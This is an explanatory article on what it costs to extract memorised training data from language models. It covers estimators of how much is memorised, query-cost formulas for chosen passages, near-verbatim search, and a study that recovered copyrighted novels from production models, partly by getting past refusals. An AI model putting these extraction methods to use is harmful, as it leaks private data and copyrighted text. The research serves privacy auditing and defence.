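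Even then, the attacker gets only a probability that the text is real. That may be enough for a phone number, because the attacker can check it with one call. But probably only the patient and the hospital could confirm a paragraph of medical notes.

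## How does the amount recovered grow with the budget?

Doubling the budget doubles a model's output but less than doubles the training data recovered, because a model can produce the same memorised passage many times. An attacker pays as much for the second copy of a software licence as for the first, but gains nothing from it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that covers part of the research behind the ChatGPT attack, makes the same point about privacy, noting that the leak happens the first time the model outputs a passage.

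Nasr and colleagues therefore separate two rates. The first is how often the model outputs any memorised text, which stays constant as long as the prompts and the model stay the same. The second is how often that text is new to the attacker, which falls as the attacker's collection grows. The first rate affects how fast an attacker can extract the available memorised text, but it can't be used to estimate how much is available.

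### What a billion tokens recovered from open models

The researchers generated a billion tokens from each of several open models. A billion tokens would have cost $2,000 at ChatGPT's 2023 output price. They counted the distinct 50-token strings that matched training data or public text. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Share of output copied | Different 50-token strings | Different strings per 100 copied tokens |
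|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 0.789% | 2,934,762 | 37 |
| RedPajama 7B | 1.438% | 2,899,995 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.515% | 1,322,674 | 26 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 23 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 18 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.220% | 591,475 | 27 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.122% | 199,520 | 16 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.094% | 108,787 | 12 |

As in the GPT-2 count, these 50-token strings overlap, so a copied run of 60 tokens contains 11 of them. GPT-Neo 6B's 2.2 million copied tokens could contain at most 44,000 non-overlapping 50-token passages, so the 591,475 strings come from far fewer passages.

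The last column divides the third by the number of copied tokens. It roughly indicates how seldom a model repeats itself, though longer copied runs also contain more strings per token. RedPajama 7B copied almost twice as much text as LLaMA 65B but produced slightly fewer different strings.

The top model in the table yielded 27 times as many strings as the bottom one. Model size explains some of this difference, as the count rose from 627,719 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA to 2.9 million for the 65-billion version. Cooper and colleagues found the same trend when they tested newer models, the OLMo 2 family, on Wikipedia passages. With false positives held to 1%, they could show memorisation of 7.62% of the passages in the 7-billion model, 9.08% in the 13-billion and 11.38% in the 32-billion.

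Falcon 40B yielded less than a sixth as many strings as Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. A poor match between Falcon's training data and the verification corpus probably doesn't explain the gap, because the corpus included RefinedWeb, part of Falcon's training data. Nasr and colleagues also found no clear link between the number of strings a model yielded and its scores on standard tests. An attacker would probably have to try a model to find out how much it leaks.

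Even a trial can give the wrong ranking of two models if it is too small. At a billion tokens, which would have cost $2,000 at the 2023 price, Pythia 1.4B had produced 37% more distinct strings than GPT-Neo 6B. But Pythia's yield of new text fell faster from about 60 billion tokens on, and GPT-Neo 6B ended with the larger total. Reaching 60 billion tokens would have cost $120,000.

The researchers then plotted the number of distinct copied strings against the total number of copied strings found, including repeats, instead of against all tokens generated. On that plot, GPT-Neo 6B had more distinct strings than Pythia 1.4B from the start. Pythia 1.4B produced copied text about twice as often, but more of it was repeated, and the repetition was a better indicator of how much copied text was left to find.

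### The chance that the next find is new

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake with a method called mark and recapture. They catch N fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch K fish and count how many, L, carry a mark. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake, so the estimate is N × K ÷ L.

The mark-recapture formula works only if every memorised string is equally likely to turn up, and in practice some turn up far more often than others. Suppose that half of a model's copied output comes from 100 common strings and the other half from a million rare ones. Two batches of 1,000 copied outputs would each contain about 600 different strings, and the batches would share about 99, nearly all of them common. The formula would put the total at about 3,600, when the true figure is just over a million.

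Nasr and colleagues used the Good–Turing estimator instead, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It doesn't assume that strings are equally likely. If n is the number of finds, counting repeats, and n₁ is the number of strings found exactly once, then

chance that the next find is new ≈ n₁ ÷ n

This is because, if we shuffle all the finds into a random order, the last one is new only if its string occurs nowhere else in the collection. Every find is equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last one is new is the share of finds whose string occurs once.

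After $200 of queries in the ChatGPT attack, roughly four in five further finds would still have been new. This estimate is the share of all finds that were strings the model produced only once. The model had produced 93% of the recovered strings once, 4% twice and the other 3% at least three times. If that last group averaged five appearances, every 100 different strings account for 116 finds (93 + 8 + 15), and 93 ÷ 116 is 80%. An average of three appearances gives 85%, and an average of nine gives 73%.

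A related formula predicts how many new strings a second, equal budget would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, illustrate it with the naturalist Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and wanted to know how many new ones another two years would bring. The answer alternates addition and subtraction:

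118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

Corbet's table lists 435 species, so doubling the work would have added at most 17% to the collection. For ChatGPT, the same sum begins 93 − 4 and comes to about 90 new strings for every 100 already found. Another $200 would therefore have recovered about 24,000 more examples, about 90% as many as the first $200.

The prediction assumes that the attacker keeps using the same mix of prompts and that the model doesn't change. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that this estimator is close to the best possible for predictions up to a doubling of the sample. The paper also shows that error increases when species tend to appear together, as overlapping strings do in long runs of copied text.

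The formula becomes unreliable very quickly beyond a doubling of the budget. To predict the results of extra queries numbering ten times the original, it multiplies the number of strings seen three times by 1,000 and the number seen four times by 10,000, so small chance variations in these counts cause large errors in the prediction. Orlitsky and colleagues found a way to reduce the effect of these terms. They also proved that, in general, no method can use a sample of n finds to predict reliably beyond about log n times the sample size. The ChatGPT attack produced around 30,000 finds, and the natural logarithm of 30,000 is about 10. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, but a prediction for 200 times the budget is well outside any range it guarantees.

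Researchers do sometimes extrapolate that far. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked models to list mathematical theorems and used a damped estimator to project what 100 times as many answers would contain. gpt-3.5-turbo had named 868 verified theorems in 600,000 answers, and the projected total was 1,064. The supply of theorems was small and mostly used up, whereas $200 of queries had come nowhere near exhausting the model's memorised text.

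### Five hundred times more output

The best long-run evidence comes from GPT-Neo 6B. Nasr and colleagues recovered 591,475 different strings from the first billion tokens it generated, and over 30 million from 500 billion tokens. At ChatGPT's 2023 price, 500 billion tokens would have cost $1 million.

If the number of strings grows as the budget raised to some power b, the two measurements fix b:

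b = ln(30,000,000 ÷ 591,475) ÷ ln(500) = 3.93 ÷ 6.21 ≈ 0.63

Doubling the budget multiplies the yield by 2^0.63, or about 1.55, and a tenfold budget multiplies it by about 4.3. Strictly proportional growth would have produced 296 million strings, about ten times what Nasr and colleagues found. They describe the growth as nearly linear even after several hundred billion tokens, and parts of the curve may look straight on a graph.

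The exponent of 0.63 is an average over the whole run. To see how it changes along the way, let p_j be the chance that a given find is string j. The expected number of different strings after n finds is

E(n) = Σ_j [1 − (1 − p_j)ⁿ]

Each term is the chance that string j has turned up at least once. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, show that this total always grows more slowly than n in the long run, and that the slope of the curve at any point is the expected number of strings seen exactly once, divided by n. The exponent at that point is therefore the share of different strings seen exactly once.

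For ChatGPT at $200, that share was 93%, so the exponent was about 0.93. The curve was still steep, as expected this early in an attack. GPT-Neo's average exponent of 0.63 includes a long stretch after most of the easily produced text had appeared.

Two recent papers on repeated sampling explain why such curves flatten gradually instead of stopping. They study models making many attempts at the same problems, but the same mathematics applies to extraction. For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average over many problems can still improve much more slowly, following a power law, if enough of them have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. In an extraction attack, the strings a model rarely produces correspond to the hard problems, and they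 keep appearing long after the common ones have been recovered.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that, under a power law, halving what remains undiscovered requires multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor. If the undiscovered share falls as n^−0.3, where n is the number of attempts, the factor is about ten, so an attacker who had spent $200 would need to spend a total of $2,000 to halve what remains and $20,000 to halve it again.

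Real attempts can do worse still, because they are often not independent. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* ran each of about 1,000 prompts ten times. With the open model OLMo 3, 1.28% of single replies contained copied text. If the replies had been independent and every prompt had the same chance of success, about 12% of prompts should have produced copied text in ten tries, but only 1.8% did. The prompts that worked tended to work again, in about seven tries out of ten, so ten times the spending brought copied text from only 1.4 times as many prompts.

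The amount recovered grows most slowly when the attacker wants one particular text. In the test of *The Da Vinci Code* on Llama 3.1 70B, recovering 12.3% of the book would take 100,000 queries per passage, and recovering 68.5% would take about 3 × 10²¹. Over that range, each tenfold increase in queries adds an average of 3.4 percentage points. An untargeted attacker can collect other documents once the easy passages run out, but an attacker who wants this novel has to keep querying the hard passages.

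### Was there a gigabyte in ChatGPT?

Nasr and colleagues used Good–Turing estimation in a simulation to estimate how much ChatGPT had memorised. At each step, a program uses the estimated probabilities to draw either a new memorised string or one already seen, then updates the counts. After 10 million simulated generations, the estimate was at least 1.5 million different 50-token strings.

The researchers call this estimate "exceptionally poor" and advise against using it. On GPT-Neo 6B, the method became accurate only after about 500 million copied strings, and they had well under a thousandth of that number from ChatGPT. With too little data, the method underestimates the total. From the first billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B output, it predicted 3.6 million strings, but the longer run found more than eight times as many. Three other estimators did worse, predicting between 2.3 and 2.5 million.

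One of those three, Chao1, estimates the minimum number of unseen strings as n₁² ÷ 2n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of strings seen once and twice. With ChatGPT's percentages, that is 93² ÷ (2 × 4), or about 1,080 unseen strings for every 100 seen. So the model had probably memorised at least about 12 times as much text as the $200 attack recovered. This agrees with the preprint's more modest claim that further queries could extract over ten times more data.

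Nasr and colleagues reached the much larger estimate of a gigabyte by assuming that ChatGPT's yield would keep growing roughly as GPT-Neo 6B's had. That would give a total of hundreds of millions of 50-token strings. They had some reason to expect a large total, because ChatGPT produced new strings at a higher rate than any open model they measured, and that rate had barely begun to fall.

A budget of $200 covers only the start of the curve, where any model with a great many rare strings will show a nearly straight line. The counts are good evidence that the model held many times more extractable strings than the attack recovered, but they don't establish whether it held 12 times as many or 200 times as many.

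The conversion to bytes is also imprecise. Hundreds of millions of separate 50-token passages would fill tens of gigabytes. They would total one gigabyte only if nearly all of them overlapped so that each added a single new token of about four characters, in which case 250 million strings would make a gigabyte. But the preprint also gives a figure of nearly a gigabyte for GPT-Neo 6B, from a measured count of just over 30 million strings. At the same number of bytes per string, ChatGPT's total would be several gigabytes.

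The gigabyte figure is therefore an educated guess at the order of magnitude. The published version of Nasr and colleagues' paper still has an appendix on extrapolation, with curves for Pythia and GPT-Neo, but it gives no total for ChatGPT. Omitting that total seems right, given how little of ChatGPT's curve they had observed.

### What a gigabyte would have cost

Nasr and colleagues did not put a price on the gigabyte, so what follows is a rough calculation from their figures. It needs a starting yield. If each of the 27,171 examples was a separate passage of 50 tokens, at four characters a token, the $200 bought about 5 megabytes. A gigabyte is 200 times that:

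If yield stays proportional to spending: 200 × $200 = $40,000

If yield grows with the 0.63 power of spending: 200^(1 ÷ 0.63) × $200 ≈ $900,000

The answer also depends on the starting yield. The preprint's count of about 10,000 examples would make it 2 megabytes, which raises every price:

| Assumed growth | Cost if $200 buys 5 MB | Cost if $200 buys 2 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $40,000 | $100,000 |
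| Exponent stays at 0.93, its value at $200 | about $60,000 | about $160,000 |
| Exponent of 0.63, GPT-Neo 6B's average | about $900,000 | about $3.8 million |

The prices that assume proportional growth are too low, because the model was already repeating itself at $200. The prices based on an exponent of 0.93 are probably too low as well, since the exponent should fall as the attack goes on. The prices based on 0.63 could be too high or too low. ChatGPT produced new text at a higher rate than GPT-Neo 6B, which could make the real cost lower. But the $900,000 figure applies GPT-Neo's average exponent to a budget 4,500 times the original, and the researchers measured that average over only a 500-fold increase. The curve could flatten further beyond that range, which would make the real cost higher.

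If ChatGPT did hold a gigabyte of recoverable text, extracting it all seems more likely to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars than $40,000. At $900,000, the average megabyte would cost $900, compared with $40 for each of the first five, and the attacker would have to check about 450 billion tokens of output.

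## How many queries does one chosen passage take?

In a targeted attack, the attacker repeatedly sends the words that precede a chosen passage until the model returns the passage. The cost depends mostly on q, the passage's extraction probability.

A query that succeeds with probability q fails with probability 1 − q. Each reply is a fresh random draw, so the chance that n queries all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ, and therefore

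chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For an overall success rate of p, the chance of total failure must be no more than 1 − p. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because log(1 − q) is negative, gives the number of queries:

n ≥ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)

When q is small, this comes to about 3 ÷ q for 95% success, so halving q doubles the bill.

In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) turned this formula into a measure of memorisation. They call a passage "(n, p)-discoverably extractable" if n queries return it at least once with probability p or more. To check the formula, they drew 1,000 replies for each of 250 Wikipedia passages from an open model, Pythia 6.9B, and the success rates matched the predictions. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, includes the measure, and *Characterizing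 Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to a newer type of model.

### What each probability costs

Suppose a query costs $0.0005, which is close to a real price. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than its flagship, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a 50-token prompt with a 50-token reply would cost $0.0006.

| Extraction probability | Queries for 95% success | Cost at $0.0005 a query |
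|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | a quarter of a cent |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 1.5 cents |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 cents |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $1.50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $150 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | $1,500 |

An attacker should budget these amounts, but one who recognises the passage and stops as soon as it appears will spend about a third as much on average, or roughly $500 in the last row.

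The formula also works backwards, from a budget to the hardest passage within reach. At this price $300 buys 600,000 queries, and

q = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 600,000) ≈ 0.000005

So $300 is enough for passages with a probability of about 5 in a million or more. At the November 2026 list prices, that minimum would be about 0.3 in a million on Claude Haiku 5.5 and 24 in a million on GPT-6.2 Astra, ignoring the cost of any reasoning that the models write before they answer. This 80-fold range is small compared with the variation in q itself.

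The formula holds for one passage and one prompt, and gives misleading results with an average q. Suppose a model always reproduces one of 100 passages and never reproduces the other 99. One query per passage recovers everything that can be recovered, but putting the average q of 1% into the formula gives a 95% chance of success after 299 queries.

### Where q comes from

A tester who has the passage and can run the model can calculate q exactly without generating any text. The tester feeds in the whole passage, usually 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of target, and a single pass through the model gives the probability of each target token given the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is q. Most of the studies below assume that the software samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so they set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescale those 40 to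 add up to one.

The same multiplication makes long passages expensive to extract. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) compare passages of 50 and 100 tokens in which the model gives each correct token a 90% probability. The shorter passage has a q of about 0.5% and the longer one about 0.0027%. At $0.0005 a query, they would cost 29 cents and $56 respectively, before counting the higher price of longer replies.

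Doubling the length of a passage squares the probability that one reply reproduces all of it. Someone who already owns the text can avoid this by asking for the two halves separately, using the first half as part of the prompt for the second. The total would be about 58 cents, the sum of the costs for each half.

For q to reach 1 in 1,000 over 50 tokens, the model has to assign the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87%. No more than three of them could have a probability as low as 10%, even if all the others had a probability of 100%. At the $300 limit, where q is 5 in a million, the geometric mean is about 78%.

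How much of a text meets this standard varies widely. Cooper and colleagues found that for Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a q of at least 1% covered 90.89% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, and passages with a q of at least 50% covered 43.26%. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey in the same training data, the figures were 0.38% and 0.12%.

The length of the prompt also matters. Cooper and colleagues tried prompts of up to 800 tokens and found that including more of the preceding text made more passages extractable, though the gains shrank as prompts grew and some stretches of the books never became extractable. A longer prompt costs more, but an attacker who sends the same one thousands of times pays less per query, because OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input rate for text it has cached from an earlier query.

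### What a single try misses

Developers usually test for memorisation with one greedy query per passage, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token. Hayes and colleagues show how this can fail with an example from Pythia 12B. The most likely token was correct 36 times in a row, but the next correct token was only the second most likely, so the greedy output diverged from the passage and never returned to it. With random sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time.

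They then measured 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the models' training data. Greedy queries recovered 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited random queries, the figures would rise to 9.04% and 16.07%. The remaining emails can't be recovered under these settings because each contains at least one token outside the model's top 40, which gives the whole email a probability of zero.

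A greedy test can also overstate the risk. With Pythia 2.8B, random sampling matches the greedy rate only after about 169 queries per email if an attacker wants to be 99.9% sure of success, or about 17 if a 50% chance is enough. An ordinary user who asks once or twice, on a service that picks tokens at random, will see less copied text than the greedy rate suggests.

The choice of test can change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo leaked more at every number of random queries.

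With enough queries, a model can produce a short text by luck, but luck explains only a small part of the Enron result. Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 emails from a spam collection that Pythia 2.8B had not seen. After 500,000 queries per email, which would cost $250 per email at the price above, 0.3% of the unseen emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails.

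### Memorised, but out of reach

Much of what a model has memorised would take far more than five hundred thousand queries to extract. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, published in July 2026, Cooper and colleagues asked how low a passage's probability can be and still count as evidence of memorisation. For each book, they based the threshold on the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage of a newer book by the same author.

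The thresholds were 10⁻²¹ for *The Da Vinci Code*, 10⁻²⁴ for Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* and 10⁻²⁷ for *The Hunger Games*. They are this low because a model is very unlikely to guess unfamiliar prose word for word. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is a thousand times more likely than anything in the newer Dan Brown novel, which is good evidence that the model learned it from the book. Extracting it would still be impractical, since it would take about 10¹⁸ queries on average.

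A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take 3 × 10²¹ queries, which would cost $1.5 billion billion at $0.0005 each. These passages are not rare, since by this test the model had memorised 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of the Coates book. Most of that text still counted as memorised when the researchers raised the thresholds 100,000-fold.

Because of this gap, Cooper and colleagues want "extractable" to require a realistic number of queries as well as a probability above the threshold. The paper uses 100,000 queries and a 95% chance of success as an illustration. At $0.0005 per query, that costs $50 a passage and works for passages whose probability of appearing in a single query is as low as about 3 in 100,000.

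Hayes and colleagues deliberately didn't recommend a limit, arguing that the right one depends on the kind of information. That seems correct, since $50 is a lot to pay for a paragraph of a paperback but very little for a working password. The dollar cost of a limit set in queries also changes with prices. At Haiku 5.5's list price, $50 would buy about 1.7 million short queries. A claim that a text is "not extractable" is therefore hard to interpret unless it comes with a budget, a price and a date.

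### Counting near misses

All of these figures count only word-for-word matches, so a reply with a single changed dash counts as a failure. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this leaves out by accepting any reply within five token edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

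Llama 1 13B gave the exact wording of one sentence from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 14.3%. Including near-exact versions raised the total to at least 71.6%. By the query formula, that cuts the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of success from 20 to 3.

Measuring this total by drawing many replies and counting the close ones quickly becomes expensive. If the true probability is 1%, it takes about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Measuring a probability of 0.1% with reasonable accuracy takes about 100,000 replies, which should produce around 100 successes, give or take ten. *The Great Gatsby* yields roughly 27,000 overlapping test passages, so sampling the whole novel at 100,000 replies per passage would take 2.7 billion replies, or $1.35 million at $0.0005 each.

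Adding up the probabilities of all the variants directly is no easier, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two tokens.

Cooper and colleagues instead adapted beam search, which follows several continuations at once. At each step, the program extends each of the 20 best partial continuations with its 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the best 20 results for the next step. After the last step, it has up to 800 complete continuations, each with an exact probability, and it adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. The sum is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped some close versions. The search takes about as much computing as generating 20 ordinary replies. In one test on Llama 2 7B, the sum was 89.4% of the probability estimated from 10,000 sampled replies.

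The researchers ran the method on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, counting a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%:

| Test | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy reply | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The extraction rate is about four times as high under the most inclusive test as under the usual one. Rates on newer Wikipedia passages, which the model could not have memorised, stayed close to zero throughout.

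The effect was larger for *The Great Gatsby*. For 1,606 passages, Llama 2 70B had less than a 0.1% chance of producing the exact text, but reached that threshold when near-exact versions counted. The exact text of 1,289 of these passages (80.3%) had a probability of zero, so no number of queries would have produced it. The chance of producing a near-exact version averaged 8.6% across the 1,606 passages, and a passage at that level takes 34 queries, which cost less than 2 cents. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

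Larger models gained more from the looser rule. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had only 76 such passages, so exact matching understates the risk most for the bigger models. How much a near miss matters depends on the target. A publisher would still recognise its novel with a misplaced space, but a password with one wrong character won't work.

### Measuring the cost in bits

Hayes and colleagues calculate q for one choice of settings, such as drawing from the top 40 tokens, but an attacker may be able to choose better ones. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) therefore propose a measure of how many queries extraction takes under the settings that are best for the attacker. Their definition follows cryptography, where a system has b bits of security if breaking it takes about 2^b attempts. They call an API "(l, b)-inextractable" if an attacker needs at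 least 2^b queries on average to extract any protected run of l tokens.

Each extra bit doubles the attacker's cost. At $0.0005 a query, 10 bits cost about 50 cents, 20 bits cost $524 and 32 bits cost $2.1 million.

To estimate b, Liu and colleagues look at the rank of each correct token, meaning its place in the model's list of likely next tokens. If the correct token ranks third, two others are at least as likely, so no setting that keeps this order can give it more than a one-third chance. The highest possible probability for a passage is therefore

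q_max = 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/r_l

where r₁ is the rank of the first token, and so on. A 50-token passage with 45 correct tokens in first place and five in second has a q_max of 1 in 32, or 5 bits. If every token ranks first, the cost is 0 bits, because one greedy query will return the passage.

No real attacker could match this figure, because doing so would mean changing the settings at every token, using ranks that depend on the text the attacker is trying to recover. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and present the figure as a worst case. It also reflects only the most easily extracted passage in the protected set, so a model that has memorised one software licence scores zero even if the other passages are hard to extract. The paper also reports the share of passages below a given number of bits, which seems more informative.

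The researchers tested open models, not live APIs. Only about 1.5% of roughly 900,000 overlapping passages of web text were extractable from Llama 3.1 8B under the older measure with the top-40 setting, even with 100,000 queries for each passage. The setting had ruled out the rest, as it did with the Enron emails. The worst-case measure has no such limit. The researchers also found that searching for a better prompt on a small model took hundreds of times more queries and barely improved on prompting with the 50 tokens that actually came before the passage.

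Their main theoretical result is that protection against membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, does not guarantee protection against extraction. Membership inference depends on how much a text's inclusion in the training data raised its probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is. A stock phrase may be easy to extract even if one more copy in the training data barely changed its probability. Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any single example, reduced extraction in their tests, but making it stricter helped little more, especially for short passages.

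Other kinds of training made extraction harder still. In a test on books, 20% of passages took less than 32 bits to extract from Llama 3.1 8B. The share fell to 0.4% for a version trained to follow instructions and then to avoid reciting its training text, and to 0.03% when that version also had API limits.

A targeted attack on one passage can be very expensive even when an untargeted attack on the same model is cheap. If an attacker will accept any one of M protected passages, the guarantee falls by up to log₂ M bits. An API with 32 bits of protection for each of a million passages guarantees only about 12 bits against extracting any one of them, which is roughly 4,100 queries, or $2.

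### When the provider hides the probabilities

Much of this depends on the model's token probabilities, which many customers can't see. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, Microsoft's Azure service returned them for five, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude returned none.

Hiding the probabilities doesn't change q. A passage with a 1% chance of appearing still appears about once in 100 queries and still costs about 15 cents. But the attacker loses a cheap way to tell which passages are worth paying for.

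About 440 of the 10,000 Enron emails had a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 queries. An attacker who could see the probabilities could drop the others early. One who couldn't would spend up to $250 on each of the remaining 9,560 or so, about $2.4 million in all, without recovering most of them. That works out at more than $5,000 for each email recovered, although the easiest ones cost a few cents.

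When probabilities are hidden, an attacker also can't use the beam search described above, which has to compare continuations at every step. This matters most for the harder passages. When Cooper and colleagues tried the search on *The Da Vinci Code*, it recovered 1.8% of the novel word for word in passages that random queries would probably not have produced in 100,000 attempts. The search took the equivalent of about 20 replies per passage. So where an attacker can use such a search, the query formula can greatly overstate the number of queries needed.

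Without probabilities, authors and auditors can only send queries and count successes, and a run of failures proves little. After n failures and no successes, they can say with 95% confidence only that q is below about 3 ÷ n. Spending $300 and finding nothing would show that the passage's probability, with that prompt, is probably below 5 in a million. That probability could still be a billion times higher than the level at which Llama 3.1 70B showed signs of having memorised *The Da Vinci Code*.

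## What does it cost to recover a whole book or article?

The first *Harry Potter* novel contains roughly 2,200 passages of 50 tokens, and only someone who already has the book can prompt a model for each one in turn. In *Extracting books from production language models*, four researchers at Stanford and Yale used a method that needs far less of the book. They gave the model the opening, usually the first sentence or two, and repeatedly asked it to continue from its own output.

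The researchers ran the tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025 on four production models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They tried thirteen books, all in copyright in the United States except *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised, so the sample favours successful extraction.

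In each test, the researchers first asked the model to continue a book's opening passage, and went on only if the reply roughly matched the book. They then kept asking for more until the model refused, its reply marked the end of the book, or they reached a limit on the number of requests. They had to bypass initial refusals from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without this.

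As a control, the researchers tried *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel by Gareth Brown published on 31 July 2025, at least six months after the models' training data ended. All four models failed at the first stage, as expected. Being in a well-known training collection evidently doesn't make a book recoverable, because the models also failed on *The Duchess War*, a romance by Courtney Milan. That book is in Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers have used for training.

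### Which words count as recovered

To allow for small changes, the researchers measured near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that appear in long, ordered, almost exact passages. They calculated it as follows:

1. Find runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the book and the output.
2. Join neighbouring runs that are no more than two words apart, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
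3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Divide the number of matching words left by the number of words in the book.

This score undercounts copying. An exact 99-word quotation adds nothing if there is no other match nearby. Passages in the wrong order may not count, and a passage that the model repeats counts only once. Words in the gaps between matches don't count either, so one 150-word stretch of *Frankenstein* added only 141 words to the score.

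The 100-word minimum is well over twice the usual 50-token threshold, so a passage that meets it is very unlikely to match by coincidence. A low percentage can still be a lot of text, since 4% of the first *Harry Potter* book is more than 3,000 words.

### The bill for one novel

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which has about 82,000 words.

| Model | Refusals bypassed | Near-verbatim recall | Requests to continue | Cost | Cost per thousand words recovered |
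|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 | $1.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 | 4 cents |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 | 14 cents |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 | 43 cents |

The last column divides each cost by the number of matching words in the study's detailed results: 76,001 for Claude, 60,974 for Gemini, 56,870 for Grok and 3,182 for GPT-4.1. Recall calculated from these counts (92.3% for Claude, for example) is slightly lower than the headline percentages, but using the headline figures would change the costs by only a few per cent.

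The most productive Gemini run cost $2.44, or 4 cents per thousand words recovered. Repeating it would cost the same only if the right settings were already known. The researchers tried different settings over a series of runs, and all their Gemini runs on this book cost $171.26, or $2.81 per thousand words recovered in the best run.

GPT-4.1 was cheap because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. The researchers were billed for 79,825 output tokens, but the 4,315 words the model contributed amount to fewer than 6,000 tokens, so they probably paid for many replies they didn't use. They recovered more text by starting afresh at each chapter and retrying after refusals, which brought their total spending on GPT-4.1 for this book to $22.36.

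The Grok figures are also slightly inconsistent, because the 24,474 output tokens billed are too few for the 72,078 words Grok generated. The study's charges for Grok fit a rate of $15 per million output tokens, so the missing output would add only about a dollar.

None of these prices includes the first stage, with the attempts needed to get past refusals, which the researchers describe as very cheap.

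### Paying to send the same text back

Extracting text from Claude cost 49 times as much as extracting it from Gemini and recovered about 25% more. Most of the money went on input, because each request to continue the story has to include everything the model has already written, and the customer pays for that text again.

Suppose the model writes n replies of t tokens each. The first request carries none of that text, the second carries t tokens, the third 2t, and so on:

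total resent = t × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = t × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Since t × n is the total output, the resent text comes to the total output multiplied by (n − 1) ÷ 2. For Claude's 480 requests and 117,843 output tokens, that gives

117,843 × 479 ÷ 2 ≈ 28.2 million tokens

The researchers recorded 28,987,543 input tokens, 2.7% more than the formula predicts. The opening passage and the instructions could easily account for the difference. The formula comes within about 4% of the recorded input for ten of the twelve books they tried to recover from Claude in this way. For the other two, *The Hobbit* and *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, the recorded input is much lower than predicted.

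Input therefore made up 99.6% of the tokens billed for recovering the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude. The cost also grows with the square of the book's length if the replies stay the same size. *Goblet of Fire* is 2.4 times as long as the first book, so recovering all of it would cost about 5.8 times as much, or nearly $700, if the model accepted prompts that long.

The researchers stopped the *Goblet of Fire* run at 600 requests, when Claude had written about 97,000 words, less than half the length of the novel. They recovered only 35.6% of the book, partly because they stopped there, but 73% of what Claude wrote matched the original.

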